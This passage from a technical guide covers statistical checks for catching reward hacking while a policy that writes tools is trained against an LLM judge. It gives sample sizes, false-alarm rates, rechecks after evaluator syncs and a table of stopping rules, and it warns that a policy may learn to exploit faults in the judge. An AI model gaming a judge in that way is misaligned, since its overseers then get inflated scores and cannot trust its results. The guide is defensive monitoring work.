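|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points |

Even this is optimistic, because a comparison of 200 with 200 will detect a real 10-point fall in accuracy only about half the time. The fall must be about 14 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The formula also assumes one tool per prompt, so that the results are independent.

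Two hundred tools would therefore have been enough to detect the 18-point fall in accuracy that Wang measured with the weakest judge, but a decline of 2 or 3 points per check could go unnoticed for some time. Wahi's strongest claim that an improvement generalises rests on a gain of two cases out of 19 held-out cases, or 10.5 points.

Using the same prompts at every check makes the results easier to compare, because hard prompts affect each check equally. If the outcome changes on only 20% of 200 prompts, a difference of about 6 points can be distinguished from noise. A larger anchor is also practical where a program can generate questions and run the code. Checking 1,000 tools requires the policy to write about as many as it did in five steps of the SMITH run. Human labels are scarcer, and a small sample can't rule out faults. If people find none in 50 tools, the true fault rate could still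 be about 6%.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. Requiring a second, fresh sample to confirm each alarm reduces this to about 3%.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its anchor score has a similar problem. If 12 checkpoints are equally good and each check uses a separate sample of 200 tools, the highest-scoring one will look almost 6 points better than it is. The final accuracy figure should therefore come from a second anchor that nobody has used to make decisions.

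### Rechecking after a sync

A sync changes the evaluator, and sometimes the judge, while the policy is also changing. To separate the effects, a builder can save about 200 tools from before the sync and test them with both the old and the new evaluator. If the same tools score 68% with the old evaluator and 55% with the new one, the evaluator has become worse at using tools. If both give 68% but the policy's new tools score lower, the tools have changed. This comparison would have helped explain step 7 of the SMITH run. If the judge also changes, the builder should test it on a saved set of labelled tools before counting its scores again.

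An outside judge can also change when its provider releases a new version. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 saved items with a new version of Jev for 14 cents, and its verdicts agreed with the old ones on 98–99% of them. Their selection rule would have suggested lowering the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.86, but they kept it at 0.93 because the change depended on one or two items. They also recommend repeating the checks in training runs, since agreement on saved items doesn't show what a policy will learn to exploit.

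### When to stop

A builder should write down the stopping rules before training, because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away bad results from a check. The thresholds below are starting points, and only the 10% alert has been tested in published work.

| Signal | How often | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A structural failure rate above 10%, after the first few steps | Every step | Pause and read the failed tools |
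| More than 1% of the judge's replies unreadable | Every step | Pause, and give no default score |
| Judge score rising while test accuracy is flat | Every step | Run the hidden anchor early |
| Hidden-anchor accuracy down, or judge-truth gap up, by more than the margin of error | Every ten steps and after each sync | Repeat on a fresh sample, and stop if it confirms the change |
| Any canary passed | Every anchor check | Stop and look for a leak |
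| People find a fault that the judge nearly always accepts | Every 20 steps | Pause and add a fixed test for it |

After a confirmed decline, the builder can return to the last checkpoint that did well on the anchor, but restoring the policy's weights isn't enough. In a loop like SMITH, the evaluator may still have weights from the decline, and the pool may contain tools the policy wrote during it. The builder needs to restore both to the same step as the policy and change the reward before resuming training, or the policy is likely to exploit the same fault again.
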